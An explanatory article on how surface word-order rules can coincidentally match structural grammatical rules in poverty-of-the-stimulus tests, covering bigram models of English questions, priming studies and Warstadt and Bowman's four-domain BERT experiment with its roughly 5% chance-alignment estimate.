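# Chance alignment: when a surface rule gives the same answers as a structural rule across several test domains

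## Surface rules, structural rules and tests that tell them apart

Chance alignment occurs when a learner follows a rule about the surface of sentences, such as word order, and that rule happens to give the same answers on a test as a rule about grammatical structure. A tester who sees only the scores will then credit the learner with a grasp of structure that it lacks. The problem arises in linguistics and psychology, where researchers want to know what people bring to language learning, and in the study of neural networks that process text. In *Can neural networks acquire a structural bias from raw linguistic data?*, Warstadt and Bowman (2020) tested BERT, a widely used network that processes text, in four areas of English grammar. They found answers in line with the structural rule in three of them and estimated the probability of that much agreement by chance at about 5%. How far to trust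 this estimate depends on how such tests work, and the standard example is the English yes-no question.

### Two rules for one question

English turns a statement into a yes-no question by moving an auxiliary verb, such as *is*, *has*, *can* or *will*, to the front. "The man is tall" has only one auxiliary to move, and it becomes "Is the man tall?" "The man who is going has seen the cat" has two, and English speakers move *has* to form "Has the man who is going seen the cat?"

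Two rules pick out *has* and so yield the correct question. One is "front the auxiliary of the main clause". The words "who is going" form a relative clause, a smaller clause inside the phrase about the man, so *is* belongs to that clause and *has* belongs to the main one. The other rule is "front the last auxiliary", which requires only recognizing auxiliaries and remembering the most recent one.

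The two rules give different answers when the relative clause describes the cat instead, as in "The man has seen the cat who is going". The main-clause rule yields the grammatical question "Has the man seen the cat who is going?", while the last-auxiliary rule yields the ungrammatical "Is the man has seen the cat who going?" A learner who had met only sentences of the earlier kind could have learned either rule, and nobody would know which until the learner had to form a question from a sentence of this kind.

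The table below lists the auxiliary that each rule moves. It includes a third rule, "front the first auxiliary", because many studies use it as the rival.

| Statement | Main clause's auxiliary | Last auxiliary | First auxiliary |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man who is going has seen the cat | has | has | is |
| The man has seen the cat who is going | has | is | has |

A sentence is ambiguous only between particular rules. The top sentence separates "main" from "first" but not from "last", while the bottom sentence separates "main" from "last" but not from "first".

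A *surface generalisation* is a rule about the visible string of words: their order, which words are adjacent, how long the sentence is, or whether a certain word occurs in it. A *linear generalisation* is a surface generalisation about word order, such as the last-auxiliary rule. A *structural generalisation*, which many authors call hierarchical, is a rule about how words group into nested phrases and clauses. Dupre explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Innateness and Language* that counting words cannot replace the structural rule for questions, because the subject of a sentence can be any length and can contain its own auxiliaries, so the main clause's auxiliary has no fixed position.

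A *domain* is one linguistic phenomenon with its own training and test sentences. Questions are one domain, and subject-verb agreement is another. Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, use the example "Dogs on the donkey play the cello". The structural rule makes the verb agree with its subject, *dogs*, and gives *play*. A linear rule that makes the verb agree with the nearest noun, *donkey*, gives *plays*. If the sentence had *donkeys* instead, both rules would give *play*.

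### Inductive bias

McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) write in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* that "any finite training set is consistent with multiple generalizations". Any rule that fits the training examples can be turned into another that also fits them by changing what it does to a sentence outside the set. For example, "Front the main clause's auxiliary, except in sentences of more than forty words" fits any collection of short sentences as well as the real rule of English does. Similarly, if the task is to sort sentences into two classes and ten sentences remain unseen, there are 2^10, or 1,024, ways to label those ten, and the training examples alone rule out none of them.

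Nearly everyone would dismiss the forty-word rule as silly, but their reason would come from them, not from the examples. McCoy and colleagues illustrate this with an invented word. Someone points to a blue triangle and calls it a *blick*. A learner who goes by shape will conclude that the word means "triangle", and one who goes by colour will conclude that it means "blue object". A learner's *inductive bias* is its preference among the rules that fit its training data equally well. For a neural network, "preference" means only a tendency to end up with one rule rather than another.

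A *structural bias* is an inductive bias towards structural generalisations, and it should show in more than one domain. McCoy and colleagues tested a type of network that reads a sentence word by word. It fronted the main clause's auxiliary in 78% of the test questions (the median over 100 training runs), but in the agreement tests it made the verb agree with the nearest noun almost every time. They concluded that whatever inclined the network towards the right auxiliary in questions could not be a general bias towards structure.

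### The poverty of the stimulus design

An experimenter can deliberately give learners data that fit more than one rule and see how they generalize. Wilson (2006), in *Learning Phonology With Substantive Bias*, did this by teaching English-speaking students a spoken game in which the *k* of *keep* turns into the *ch* of *cheap*. One group heard the change only before the vowel of *cape*, and the other heard it only before the vowel of *keep*. Neither group heard *k* before the other group's vowel, so neither had any evidence about what should happen there. When Wilson tested everyone on both vowels, participants who had learned the change before the *cape* vowel extended it to the *keep* vowel, but those who had learned it before the *keep* vowel did not extend it to the *cape* vowel. The lessons had the same form, so the asymmetry had to come from the participants' nature or earlier experience.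 Wilson named this approach the "poverty of the stimulus method".

Applied to grammar, the design has three steps.

1. Train the learner on *ambiguous data*, examples whose answers fit both a structural rule and a surface rule.
2. Test it on *disambiguating data*, examples on which those two rules give different answers.
3. Infer from the answers which of the two rules the learner prefers.

Warstadt and Bowman compare the rules "main" and "last", so they train on sentences like the top one in the table and test on sentences like the bottom one. McCoy and colleagues compare "main" with "first", so their training questions resemble the bottom sentence and their test questions resemble the top one.

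The tests also differ in the form of the answer. McCoy and colleagues have the network write out the question and check its first word. Warstadt and Bowman have the network sort sentences into two classes, using *minimal pairs*, which are pairs of sentences that differ only in the feature under test and carry opposite labels. Yamaguchi and colleagues compare the probabilities that a network assigns to the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in such a pair. They also train a network first on another language, with text that includes sentences that distinguish the two rules, and then on English text without such sentences. Training on German first raised accuracy on English agreement from 52.8% to 54.5%, where guessing would give 50%.

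Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, explain how to interpret scores in the question task. On new ambiguous sentences, a network scores 100% with either rule. On disambiguating sentences, it scores 100% if it always applies the structural rule and 0% if it always applies the linear one. A score of 0% is therefore as informative as 100%, since a network must follow a consistent rule to be wrong every time, but scores in between are harder to interpret.

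The design takes its name from Noam Chomsky's argument about children. Children learning English settle on the structural rule for questions, although a linear rule would be just as simple. Chomsky argues that the speech they hear hardly ever contains sentences that would decide between the two rules, so the preference for structure cannot come from that speech and must be innate. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) cite an older estimate that such sentences make up fewer than 0.1% of those addressed to children, and count 0.22% themselves. Critics reply that the rest of the language may contain plenty of indirect evidence for structure.

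*Large Language Models and the Argument From the Poverty of the Stimulus* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2022) points out that the dispute is hard to settle by studying children because nobody can control what a child hears over several years. Experimenters can control what goes into a laboratory game or a network, and what some animals experience. *Poverty of the Stimulus Revisited* (Berwick, Pietroski, Chomsky and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment in which researchers let novice bees forage only on a few sunny late afternoons. On their first outing under a heavily overcast morning sky, the bees still found the food, and back at the hive they danced directions that were correct for a morning sun they had never seen. In experiments like these the researchers limit the evidence themselves, so the design does not depend on whether Chomsky was right about children.

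### Having the information and using it

BERT is a neural network that Google researchers built to process sentences. During *pretraining*, the training program hides some of the words in a large quantity of ordinary text, and the network learns to predict them from the words around them. Nobody labels the text or marks its grammar. *Fine-tuning* then adjusts the network's existing settings through a much shorter round of training on labelled examples of one task. When researchers apply the poverty of the stimulus design to BERT, they introduce the ambiguous examples during fine-tuning.

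Warstadt and Bowman observe that a learner's inductive bias need not be a fixed part of its make-up, since a network already trained on a lot of text brings what it learned there to the ambiguous examples. They asked whether text alone could give a network a structural bias that it did not start with.

That question is different from whether BERT represents structure at all, though the two are easy to confuse. Lin, Tan and Frank (2019) gave good evidence in *Open Sesame* that it does. They left BERT's settings unchanged and trained a very simple classifier to find the main clause's auxiliary from BERT's internal representation of one word at a time. In the training sentences, such as "the cat will sleep", the main clause's auxiliary was always the first auxiliary. In the test sentences, such as "the cat that can meow will sleep", it never was. With the smaller of two versions of BERT, the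 classifier was nearly perfect on the test from the fourth to the eleventh of the twelve layers. Because the classifier received only one word's representation at a time, it could not work out the sentence's structure itself, so the information must already have been in the representation.

Warstadt and Bowman raise the possibility that BERT could have acquired knowledge of structure and still generalise from surface features when fine-tuned on a task that a surface rule would also solve. In the sense they test for, a network has a structural bias if it goes on to use the structural feature rather than the surface one.

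McCoy and colleagues trained two networks to form questions, one that processed sentences word by word and one built around each sentence's grammatical tree. When the training examples distinguished the two rules, both networks learned whichever rule the examples supported and picked the right opening word 100% of the time. When the examples were ambiguous, the tree-based network moved the main clause's auxiliary to the front in 99% of test questions, while the word-by-word network almost always moved the first auxiliary. Both networks could learn either rule, so their abilities do not explain this difference.

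### The rule that nobody named

The inference in the third step rules out one of two candidate rules and concludes that the learner follows the other. The experimenter chose those candidates, and the learner may not follow either of them.

In *How poor is the stimulus?*, Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023) trained networks on transcripts of speech to children, then had them turn statements into questions to test whether they moved the main auxiliary or the first one. For some pairs of auxiliaries, the networks usually moved the first. For others, they usually moved the same word wherever it stood, following a rule based on particular words rather than order or structure. Sometimes the question began with an auxiliary that was not in the statement. Qin and colleagues found that some training runs never settled on a general rule. In some of these, the network memorised the sentence patterns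 in its training data, and in others it shifted between the linear and structural rules throughout training.

Experimenters can rule out a competing rule once they have thought of it. McCoy and colleagues varied the position of the main clause's auxiliary in their training sentences, so that a rule like "front the last auxiliary" would already fail in training. One of Yedetore and colleagues' tests lacked this safeguard, and they note that a network could have passed it with the last-auxiliary rule. This did not affect their conclusion, because the networks failed. Failure on disambiguating data is strong evidence that a learner has not adopted the structural rule, while success is weaker evidence that it has, so Yedetore and colleagues treat good scores on their tests as necessary but not sufficient for human-like learning.

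Warstadt and Bowman had to interpret BERT's successes. They concede that more training and test data can rule out more surface rules but never all of them, and they call this a fundamental limitation of the design: "It is not possible to determine that BERT is adopting any particular generalization." Their tests could establish that BERT's answers matched those of the structural rule, but a surface rule they hadn't listed might have produced the same answers.

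## How a surface rule can pass a structural test by accident

Someone who calls a result *chance alignment* makes three claims. The first is that some surface rule gives the same answers as the structural rule on the test sentences but different answers on others. The second is that the learner follows that surface rule. The third is that the two rules agree on the test by accident, either through luck with individual sentences or because the way the tester built them happened to supply a cue. These claims need very different amounts of evidence, and the claim that a fitting surface rule exists needs none.

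### A surface rule that fits always exists

Many different rules can fit any finite set of training examples, and the same is true of any finite test. Suppose a test asks the learner to turn 100 statements into questions. One surface rule lists the correct auxiliary for each of the 100 statements and, for any other statement, fronts the last auxiliary. This rule scores 100% on the test, and it also fits ambiguous training data in which the last auxiliary was always the right one.

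The philosopher Nelson Goodman found the same difficulty in all reasoning from past cases to new ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Nelson Goodman* describes his best-known example, in which a gemologist has examined many emeralds before some time *t* and found them all green. Goodman defines "grue" to apply to things examined before *t* if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is therefore both green and grue, so the observations support "all emeralds are grue" exactly as well as "all emeralds are green". But if all emeralds are grue, the next one, examined after *t*, will be blue. Infinitely many words of this kind fit the same observations.

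"Grue" looks like a cheat because its definition mentions a time, much as the list rule looks like a cheat because it mentions the test sentences. Goodman replied that this depends on the language one starts from. Let "bleen" apply to things examined before *t* if they are blue and to all others if they are green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention a time to define "green", as "grue if examined before *t*, otherwise bleen". Goodman argued that people predict with "green" because they have used it in so many predictions before, which he called *entrenchment*. Entrenchment depends on human habits, so a neural network may not rank rules in the same order.

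The fact that some surface rule would pass a test is a problem only if the learner being tested adopted such a rule, and a score alone cannot settle whether it did. *Rashomon Alignment* (2026) illustrates this with two classifiers that sort points on a plane. Both scored 94% on the test points, but they gave the same answer on only 45% of the plane. The test points happened to lie where the two sets of errors balanced out.

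### A model that counts word pairs

One early language model was simple enough for researchers to find out exactly why it scored as it did. In *Uncovering the Richness of the Stimulus* (2005), the psychologists Florencia Reali and Morten Christiansen argued that speech to children contains enough indirect evidence to pick out correct complex questions, even if the children never hear one. Their simplest learner was a *bigram model*, which records only how often each word directly follows each other word.

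*Reappraising Poverty of Stimulus Argument* (2003), an earlier version of the study, described the method. The training text came from recordings of nine mothers talking to children between 13 and 21 months old. Most of the sentences were short, such as "Where is my apple?", and none was a question of the kind in the test. The test had 100 pairs like "Is the lady who is there eating?" and the ungrammatical "Is the lady who there is eating?" All the grammatical questions followed one template, "Is (noun phrase) who/that is A B?", and the ungrammatical versions swapped the second *is* with A. The model picked the more probable sentence in each pair, given its counts. It picked the grammatical one in 95% of pairs in the 2003 study and 96% in the 2005 study, compared with 50% for guessing.

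A bigram model does not represent phrases or clauses, so it cannot use a structural rule, and some surface feature must have produced that score. To find it, Kam, Stoyneshka and colleagues (2008), in *Bigrams and the Richness of the Stimulus*, rebuilt the model, trained it on 9,643 utterances from the same recordings and wrote 100 test pairs of their own on the same template. The model got 87 right, and they then analysed the sentences part by part.

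One of their pairs was "Is the little boy who is crying hurt?" and "Is the little boy who crying is hurt?" The two sentences share the word pairs "is the", "the little", "little boy" and "boy who", which therefore cannot favour either version. Three word pairs in each sentence are left. For each of them the model averages two fractions:

estimate for "who is" = ½ × (count of "who is" ÷ count of "who") + ½ × (count of "is" ÷ all words)

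The frequency of the second word keeps the estimate above zero when the pair never occurs in the training text. "Who is" occurs 12 times in that text. In an earlier report, *Statistics vs. UG in language acquisition* (2005), Kam and colleagues counted 47 occurrences of *who*, so the first term of the sum is ½ × 12/47, or 0.1277. The general frequency of *is* adds 0.0072. For "is crying", the first term is zero because *crying* occurs only after *you*, *she's* and *he's*, and the model treats *she's* as a single word.

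The table gives all six estimates in thousandths.

| Version | First differing pair | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical | who is: 127.66 + 7.18 = 134.84 | is crying: 0 + 0.04 = 0.04 | crying hurt: 0 + 0.03 = 0.03 |
| Ungrammatical | who crying: 0 + 0.04 = 0.04 | crying is: 0 + 7.18 = 7.18 | is hurt: 0 + 0.03 = 0.03 |

(Kam and colleagues label the scale as hundred-thousandths, but their counts yield thousandths. The comparison comes out the same either way.)

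We can compare the sentences by multiplying the estimates in each row. "Is crying" and "who crying" cancel because both estimates depend only on how common *crying* is. "Crying hurt" and "is hurt" cancel for the same reason. The remaining estimates are 134.84 for "who is" and 7.18 for "crying is", which makes the grammatical question about 19 times as probable as the other. If "who is" had never occurred in the training text, its estimate would also have been 7.18, and the two questions would have been equally probable.

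Every grammatical question built from the template contains "who is" or "that is", and its ungrammatical partner contains neither. Kam and colleagues traced 80 of the 87 successes to these two word pairs. The model could fail only when other pairs in the ungrammatical version were frequent enough to outweigh them.

Kam and colleagues called the model's success "in a sense a lucky fluke". Relative clauses had contributed nothing to the cue. All 12 cases of "who is" came from questions such as "Who is in there?", and all 23 cases of "that is" came from statements such as "That is a rose". The training text contained 19 relative clauses introduced by a relative pronoun, but neither word pair occurred in any of them. English happens to open relative clauses with the same *who* it uses to ask about people and the same *that* it uses to point at things.

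### The scores without the cue

If the diagnosis was right, removing the cue should lower the score, so Kam and colleagues removed it in two ways. They relabelled every relative pronoun in the training and test text as "who-rel" or "that-rel", to imitate languages such as Finnish and Hebrew, where relative pronouns look like no other word. Separately, they replaced every relative pronoun with *the*, because relative pronouns share their form with articles in some languages, such as German.

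They also changed the type of question while leaving English as it is. In "Is the wagon your sister is pushing red?", the wagon is the object of the relative clause, and *is* follows *sister*, a word that changes from one example to the next. "Does the boy who plays the drum want a cookie?" has no *is*. Finally, they trained the model on 21,557 utterances of Dutch, which forms questions by fronting the main verb itself. The last column of the table, which is not in their paper, gives the expected score if a coin toss settled every tie.

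| Test | Right | Wrong | Undecided | Right, with ties split evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original template | 87% | 13% | 0% | 87% |
| Relative pronouns relabelled | 18% | 36% | 46% | 41% |
| Relative pronouns replaced by *the* | 18% | 37% | 45% | 40.5% |
| Object relative clauses | 35% | 15% | 50% | 60% |
| Questions with *do* | 49% | 51% | 0% | 49% |
| Dutch (40 pairs) | 32.5% | 55% | 12.5% | 38.75% |

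A score of 18% overstates the model's preference for the wrong question, which it picked in 36 or 37 pairs out of 100. Nearly half the pairs were undecided because everything cancelled, as it would have done for the crying boy without "who is". Ties are rare in the questions with *do*, because moving the verb also changes its form (*plays* becomes *play*), so the two versions contain different words.

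The model did better on object relative clauses than "35%" suggests, because it was right in 35 of the 50 cases where it could decide. Kam and colleagues concluded that no combination of cues favored the grammatical version, which is somewhat stronger than these figures support. Still, the model could not decide on half the pairs, and guessing on those would raise its expected score only to 60%, far below 87%.

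The model's probabilities are an even poorer guide to grammar when the sentences are not a matched pair. Kam and colleagues (2005) noted that the same measure ranks "Scared you want to the doggie" above "She can hear what we're saying". Researchers still disagree about how much a forced choice within a pair can show. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports two objections to the method: people can judge a sentence without seeing its partner, and the probability a language model gives to a sentence may depend mainly on its meaning.

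This does not show that learners without structure must fail on complex questions. For her dissertation, *Contributions of Statistical Induction to Models of Syntax Acquisition* (2009), Kam gave the model more text, labels for parts of speech, and counts of three-word sequences. Scores improved modestly, but none of these versions did well on all the types of question. The model did well on all of them only when she replaced each noun phrase with a single symbol, which gave it the grouping of words that a structural rule relies on.

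Fitz, in *Statistical Learning of Complex Questions* (2010), got further without supplying any structure. Fitz's learner received the words of a question in no particular order and had to arrange them. It used counts of adjacent words and a record of which words tend to come before others in a sentence. The training sentences, from a small artificial version of English, included no questions with relative clauses. The test used several auxiliaries and several types of relative clause, and Fitz split endings such as *-ing* from their verbs so that the learner could not succeed just by avoiding odd sequences like "that running". The learner produced 91% of the questions correctly, including 71% of those with object relative clauses, and none of its errors came from moving the wrong auxiliary. Models that used only sequences of two or three words produced no correct object-relative questions.

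Fitz's language was far tidier than real speech to children, but the result still matters for chance alignment. Varying the test sentences had removed the cue that Kam and colleagues found, yet a different surface statistic still did well.

### Giving the test to learners that cannot use structure

Kodner and Gupta (2020), in *Overestimation of Syntactic Representation in Neural Language Models*, used an indirect method because nobody can break a neural network's answer down into six small numbers. They gave a test meant to detect knowledge of sentence structure to learners that had no access to that structure. If such learners pass, passing is not evidence of that knowledge.

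The test came from Prasad, van Schijndel and Linzen (2019), in *Using Priming to Uncover the Organization of Syntactic Representations in Neural Language Models*. It imitates *priming*, a psychological effect in which people who have read several sentences with the same structure come to expect more of them. Prasad and colleagues gave trained networks a little more training on 20 sentences of one type, then measured how much more probable 50 new sentences had become. They reasoned that if this raised the probability of new sentences of the same type more than that of other types, the network must represent what sentences of that type have in common.

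Prasad and colleagues used seven types of sentence. Five each contained a different kind of relative clause, as in "The conspiracy that the employee welcomed divided the beautiful country". The other two instead joined two verbs with *and*, as in "The conspiracy welcomed the employee and divided the beautiful country". The effect appeared in all seven, and they concluded that the networks track abstract properties of sentences.

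They recognized that a network trained further on the first of those sentences might learn only that the third word is *that*, or that a sentence contains three determiners. To make these surface cues less reliable, they mixed singular and plural nouns and added optional adjectives and adverbs.

Kodner and Gupta suspected that cues remained. The words "that the" might turn up often in one type of relative clause and never in another. And since Prasad and colleagues had mostly kept their sentences plausible, verbs that suit one type of sentence might also resemble each other in the rest of the training text. They tested each possibility with its own learner:

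- A word-sequence model, which predicts a word from at most the three words before it, can pick up local word order but not phrases or clauses.
- The scrambled-input networks were Prasad and colleagues' own kind of network, but their extra training used sentences with the words in random order. They could pick up the vocabulary of a sentence type but not its syntax.

The word-sequence model and the scrambled-input networks each reproduced the effect in six of the seven types, though one of the word-sequence model's six differences was not statistically significant. The word-sequence model failed on relative clauses like "that was welcomed by the employee", where it showed the reverse effect. The scrambled-input networks showed their largest relative effect on that type and failed on one of the types with *and*. For each type, word order or vocabulary was therefore enough to reproduce the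 effect.

The scrambled-input networks' effect was about ten times as large as the word-sequence model's, but still smaller than the effect Prasad and colleagues found with intact sentences. A defender of the original conclusion could argue that structure accounts for that difference. Kodner and Gupta hypothesize that word order and vocabulary together account for it, but they did not test a learner that had both and lacked structure. Their stronger point is that Prasad and colleagues never specified how large an effect would count as success, so either substitute could have supported the same conclusion.

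Kodner and Gupta's result shows more than Goodman's argument does, because their learners picked up workable surface cues through ordinary training, whereas an ordinary learner would be unlikely to learn a surface rule that is a list of 100 memorised answers. The result shows less than Kam and colleagues established about the bigram model, because the networks in the original study may have relied on something other than those cues.

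Some of what the two earlier studies recommended is now common practice. Yang and colleagues describe the early word-pair results as "surface-level success". They vary both the auxiliary and the kind of relative clause in their test questions, and they train word-sequence models alongside neural networks. *BLiMPPI* (2026), a multilingual test of words like *any* that depend on negation, includes a word-sequence model that scores 63.2% on average. A network's score on that test is therefore more informative when compared with 63.2% than with the 50% expected from guessing.

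### Confound or coincidence

The bigram model's success was not a "fluke" in the sense of lucky guessing. Someone who tossed a coin for each of the 100 pairs would get 87 or more right less than once in a hundred trillion attempts. The result was also repeatable. Kam and colleagues got 84% with another set of sentences on the same template, and the model still scored 83% on sentences they wrote to work against it.

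A *systematic confound*, such as "who is", is a feature that goes with the right answer throughout a test because of how the tester built the sentences. Sentences from the same template share the confound, so testing more of them makes the result look more reliable without making the structural explanation any more likely.

A *true coincidence* has no such source. A rule that has nothing to do with grammar and picks the right sentence in half of all possible pairs has a 1 in 16 chance of getting four randomly chosen pairs all right, but only about a one in a million chance of getting 20 all right. Even if it gets the first four right, it will get only about half of new pairs right.

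Goodman drew a related contrast between two kinds of general statement. If every piece of copper tested so far conducts electricity, we have good reason to expect the next piece to conduct it. If every man in a room is a third son, we have no reason to expect the next man who walks in to be one. A coincidence on a test is like the room of third sons in that it doesn't support predictions. A confound does, but only about sentences from the same template.

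Researchers can make luck with individual sentences negligible by using a computer to fill a template thousands of times, but this does not remove luck in the choice of template. Reali and Christiansen unintentionally introduced "who is" into their test through two choices that looked harmless. They used *is* in both clauses, and they used relative clauses in which *who* or *that* is the subject. If they had used object relative clauses instead, a model like Kam and colleagues' would have scored about 35%, and nobody would have thought it had learned anything about questions.

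It can be an accident that a template contains a usable cue and that the cue points to the right answer, but every sentence built on the template then repeats that accident. In a large test, chance alignment therefore looks completely consistent within one domain, and the tester can see that it is accidental only by moving to another. Warstadt and Bowman count domains, not sentences, when they estimate the probability of chance alignment, because an accident in one domain should not recur in the next unless the two templates share the words or constructions that carry the cue. They knew about the cue "who is" and wrote sentences to control for it, so their estimate has to cover the cues that nobody had noticed.

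## The BERT experiment and its estimate of chance alignment

Warstadt and Bowman applied the poverty of the stimulus design to BERT in four areas of English grammar.

### Four domains

The table shows one training pair and one test pair from each domain. In the first three domains, class A contains acceptable sentences and class B unacceptable ones. In the tense domain, all the sentences are acceptable, and class A contains those whose relative clause has a past-tense verb.

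| Domain | Set | Class A | Change that gives the class B sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Training pair | Has the man who is going seen the cat? | *Is* moves to the front instead of *has*: "Is the man who going has seen the cat?" |
| | Test pair | Has the man seen the cat who is going? | *Is* moves to the front instead of *has*: "Is the man has seen the cat who going?" |
| Reflexive pronouns | Training pair | The boy that loves himself talks to ladies. | *Themselves* replaces *himself* |
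| | Test pair | The boy that loves ladies talks to himself. | *Themselves* replaces *himself* |
| Polarity items | Training pair | Kids who saw the cats won't get any dogs. | *The* and *any* trade places: "Kids who saw any cats won't get the dogs." |
| | Test pair | Kids who won't see any cats get the dogs. | *Any* and *the* trade places: "Kids who won't see the cats get any dogs." |
| Tense | Training pair | The critic who sang arias praised a lady. | *Sings* replaces *sang* |
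| | Test pair | The critic praised a lady who sang arias. | *Sings* replaces *sang* |

For questions, the linear rule is again "front the last auxiliary".

A *reflexive pronoun*, such as *himself*, must refer back to a noun phrase that matches it in person and number and that *c-commands* it. Roughly, a phrase c-commands whatever it combines with and everything inside that. In "The boy that loves ladies talks to themselves", *ladies* combines only with *loves*, so it does not c-command *themselves*. The whole subject, "the boy that loves ladies", does c-command the pronoun, but it is singular, so the sentence is unacceptable. The linear rule accepts the sentence because it requires only that a matching noun phrase come before the pronoun, and *ladies* does.

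*Negative polarity items* are words such as *any* and *ever*, which usually need a negative word. "Kids won't get any dogs" is fine, but "Kids get any dogs" is not. The negative word has to c-command the polarity item. In "Kids who won't see the cats get any dogs", *won't* is inside the relative clause, so it does not c-command *any* in the main clause, and the sentence is ungrammatical. The linear rule accepts the sentence because it requires only that the negative word come before the polarity item. Warstadt and Bowman adapted the polarity and reflexive sentences from the large collection of computer-generated minimal pairs in Marvin and Linzen's *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (2018).

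In the tense domain, the structural rule depends on the verb of the relative clause, and the linear rule depends on the first verb in the sentence. Warstadt and Bowman included this task because BERT might have learned during pretraining which sentences are acceptable. It could then pass the other tests by using that knowledge, without forming a new rule from the ambiguous examples.

Pretraining may well have taught BERT the structural rule for questions. Warstadt (2022) observes in *Artificial Neural Networks as Models of Human Language Acquisition* that when an English question has several auxiliaries, the fronted one is nearly always both the first and the main one. Ordinary text must therefore contain plenty of questions like "Have you met the man who is coming?", which contradict the last-auxiliary rule. Questions that contradict "front the first auxiliary" are much rarer, but Warstadt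 estimates that the pretraining text of networks like BERT still contains about a hundred thousand of them. There is no reason to expect that pretraining taught BERT to sort sentences by the tense of an embedded verb, so a structural result on that task is better evidence of a bias.

### Training and scoring

A program generated the sentences by filling templates from a vocabulary of more than 1,000 items, which were labeled for grammar and meaning to keep the combinations well formed. It produced the sentences in sets of four, like those in the table, so that the training pair and the test pair in each set used similar words. Each domain had 10,000 examples for training, 10,000 for testing and 10,000 for monitoring progress during training.

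Warstadt and Bowman put a small classifier on top of the larger version of BERT and trained the two together. They did this 20 times in each domain. These *restarts* differed only in the random numbers that set the classifier's starting state.

They counted a pair as correct only if BERT labeled both sentences correctly. A classifier that guessed at random would get 25% of pairs right, because there are four ways to label two sentences. A classifier that accepted every sentence would get half the sentences right but none of the pairs. BERT scored above 90% in every domain on new pairs from the training templates, so it had learned some rule that fit the training examples. The test pairs show how that rule extends to the other sentence pattern.

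### Results in the four domains

| Domain | Median of 20 restarts | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Over 99% | Every restart over 99% |
| Reflexive pronouns | Over 92% | Some near 50%, best over 99% |
| Tense | Over 99% | Two restarts between 75% and 90% |
| Polarity items | About 0% | Best 32% |

These figures come from the revised version of the paper. The conference version gives the same median for questions but a minimum above 95%. The difference does not affect the argument.

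The reflexive results varied more between restarts than the median suggests. Some restarts did well on the training examples but got only about half the test pairs right. On the other half, they tended to give the labels that the linear rule predicts. No restart followed the linear rule consistently, but these did not follow the structural rule consistently either. Every restart began with the same pretrained BERT, so any preference it had for the structural rule was weak enough that the classifier's random starting state could override it.

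### Two readings of the polarity result

The polarity classifiers labelled the training pairs perfectly but failed the test almost completely. Fourteen of the 20 restarts did not label the test pairs consistently. The other six all accepted the unacceptable test sentence and rejected the acceptable one. Warstadt and Bowman had expected a different labelling from the linear rule, which accepts both sentences because *won't* comes before *any* in each.

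Two different rules produce this labelling:

- Accept a sentence if the polarity item is near the end. This is a surface rule.
- Accept a sentence if the polarity item is in the main clause. This is a structural rule, though not the one English has.

The experiment cannot separate them. In all these sentences the relative clause belongs to the subject, so a polarity item in the main clause always comes near the end. Moving the relative clause to the object would separate the two rules. In "The kids won't feed any dogs that chased the cats", *any* is in the main clause but comes early. In "The kids fed the dogs that won't chase any cats", it comes late but is in the relative clause. (These examples are not from the paper, which says only that further experiments are needed.)

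In their abstract, Warstadt and Bowman say that BERT made a linear generalisation in this domain. Their discussion is more careful, rightly I think, because the data do not support the abstract's claim. If the main-clause reading is right, the six consistent restarts followed a structural rule here as well, but the wrong one.

People also misjudge sentences like these, sometimes accepting a polarity item because of a negative word in the wrong clause. This effect is called the *polarity illusion*, and Warstadt and Bowman suggest that this domain may have been a poor place to look for a human-like structural bias. However, the illusion does not explain the results of the six restarts. It could lead someone to accept "Kids who won't see the cats get any dogs", but not to reject "Kids who won't see any cats get the dogs".

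In *Investigating a neural language model's replicability of psycholinguistic experiments*, Shin, Yi and Song (2023) hid the word *ever* in 150 sets of three sentences and measured its *surprisal*, which is higher when the network gives a word a lower probability. Average surprisal was 1.3 when *no* was in the main clause, 10.6 when it was in the relative clause, and 12.2 when *no* was absent. Although they used a smaller version of BERT and a different polarity item, the large gap between 1.3 and 10.6 suggests that pretraining teaches BERT where the negative word has to be, and that the fine-tuned classifiers did not use this information.

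### Surface rules that could explain the successes

A surface rule might also explain the three good results. Warstadt and Bowman discuss one such rule for questions, based on the same cue that had helped the bigram model. In the table, only the two acceptable questions have a relative pronoun next to an auxiliary (*who is*), so a classifier could pass by looking for that combination. To prevent this, they included acceptable questions such as "Has the man who went seen the cat?", in which an ordinary verb follows *who*.

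This control does not rule out a similar rule that rejects any sentence in which *who* comes directly before a form like *going*, which cannot be the only verb in a clause. That rule correctly labels all four questions in the table and the added one. Surface rules also fit the examples from the other two domains. The reflexive examples fit the rule that the pronoun must match the first noun in the sentence. In the tense examples, the main verb is always past, so a classifier could check whether every verb is past. None of these three rules is in the paper, and the full datasets may contain sentences that break them, but they show how easily a surface rule can fit both the training pair and the test pair.

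Mueller, Frank and colleagues (2022) raise a related concern about the test format in *Coloring the Blank Slate*. A network that only has to tell acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones may in many cases succeed by relying on familiar word pairs, so a high score can overstate how much syntax it has learned.

### The argument, step by step

Warstadt and Bowman accept that other surface rules probably fit their results. Their reply is that such a rule would have to fit by accident in one domain after another. They make the argument in a few sentences and leave some of the steps unstated. In full, it goes as follows:

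1. In each domain, BERT follows either the structural rule or some surface rule.
2. There are four ways to label a test pair, since each of its two sentences can go into either class.
3. There are a great many possible surface rules, so assume that an arbitrary one is equally likely to produce any of the four labellings.
4. Only one labelling matches the structural rule. A classifier that follows a surface rule therefore has a 1 in 4 chance of matching it in any one domain.
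5. A match in one domain does not make a match in another more or less likely.
6. The probability of a match in at least three of the four domains is then 13/256, or about 5%.
7. BERT's answers matched the structural rule in three domains.
8. When results from unrelated domains agree and coincidence is this improbable, Occam's razor favours the single explanation that BERT has a structural bias.

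Warstadt and Bowman do not state step 5 outright, although they speak of "unrelated domains". The calculation depends on step 5, because without it the probabilities for the separate domains cannot simply be multiplied.

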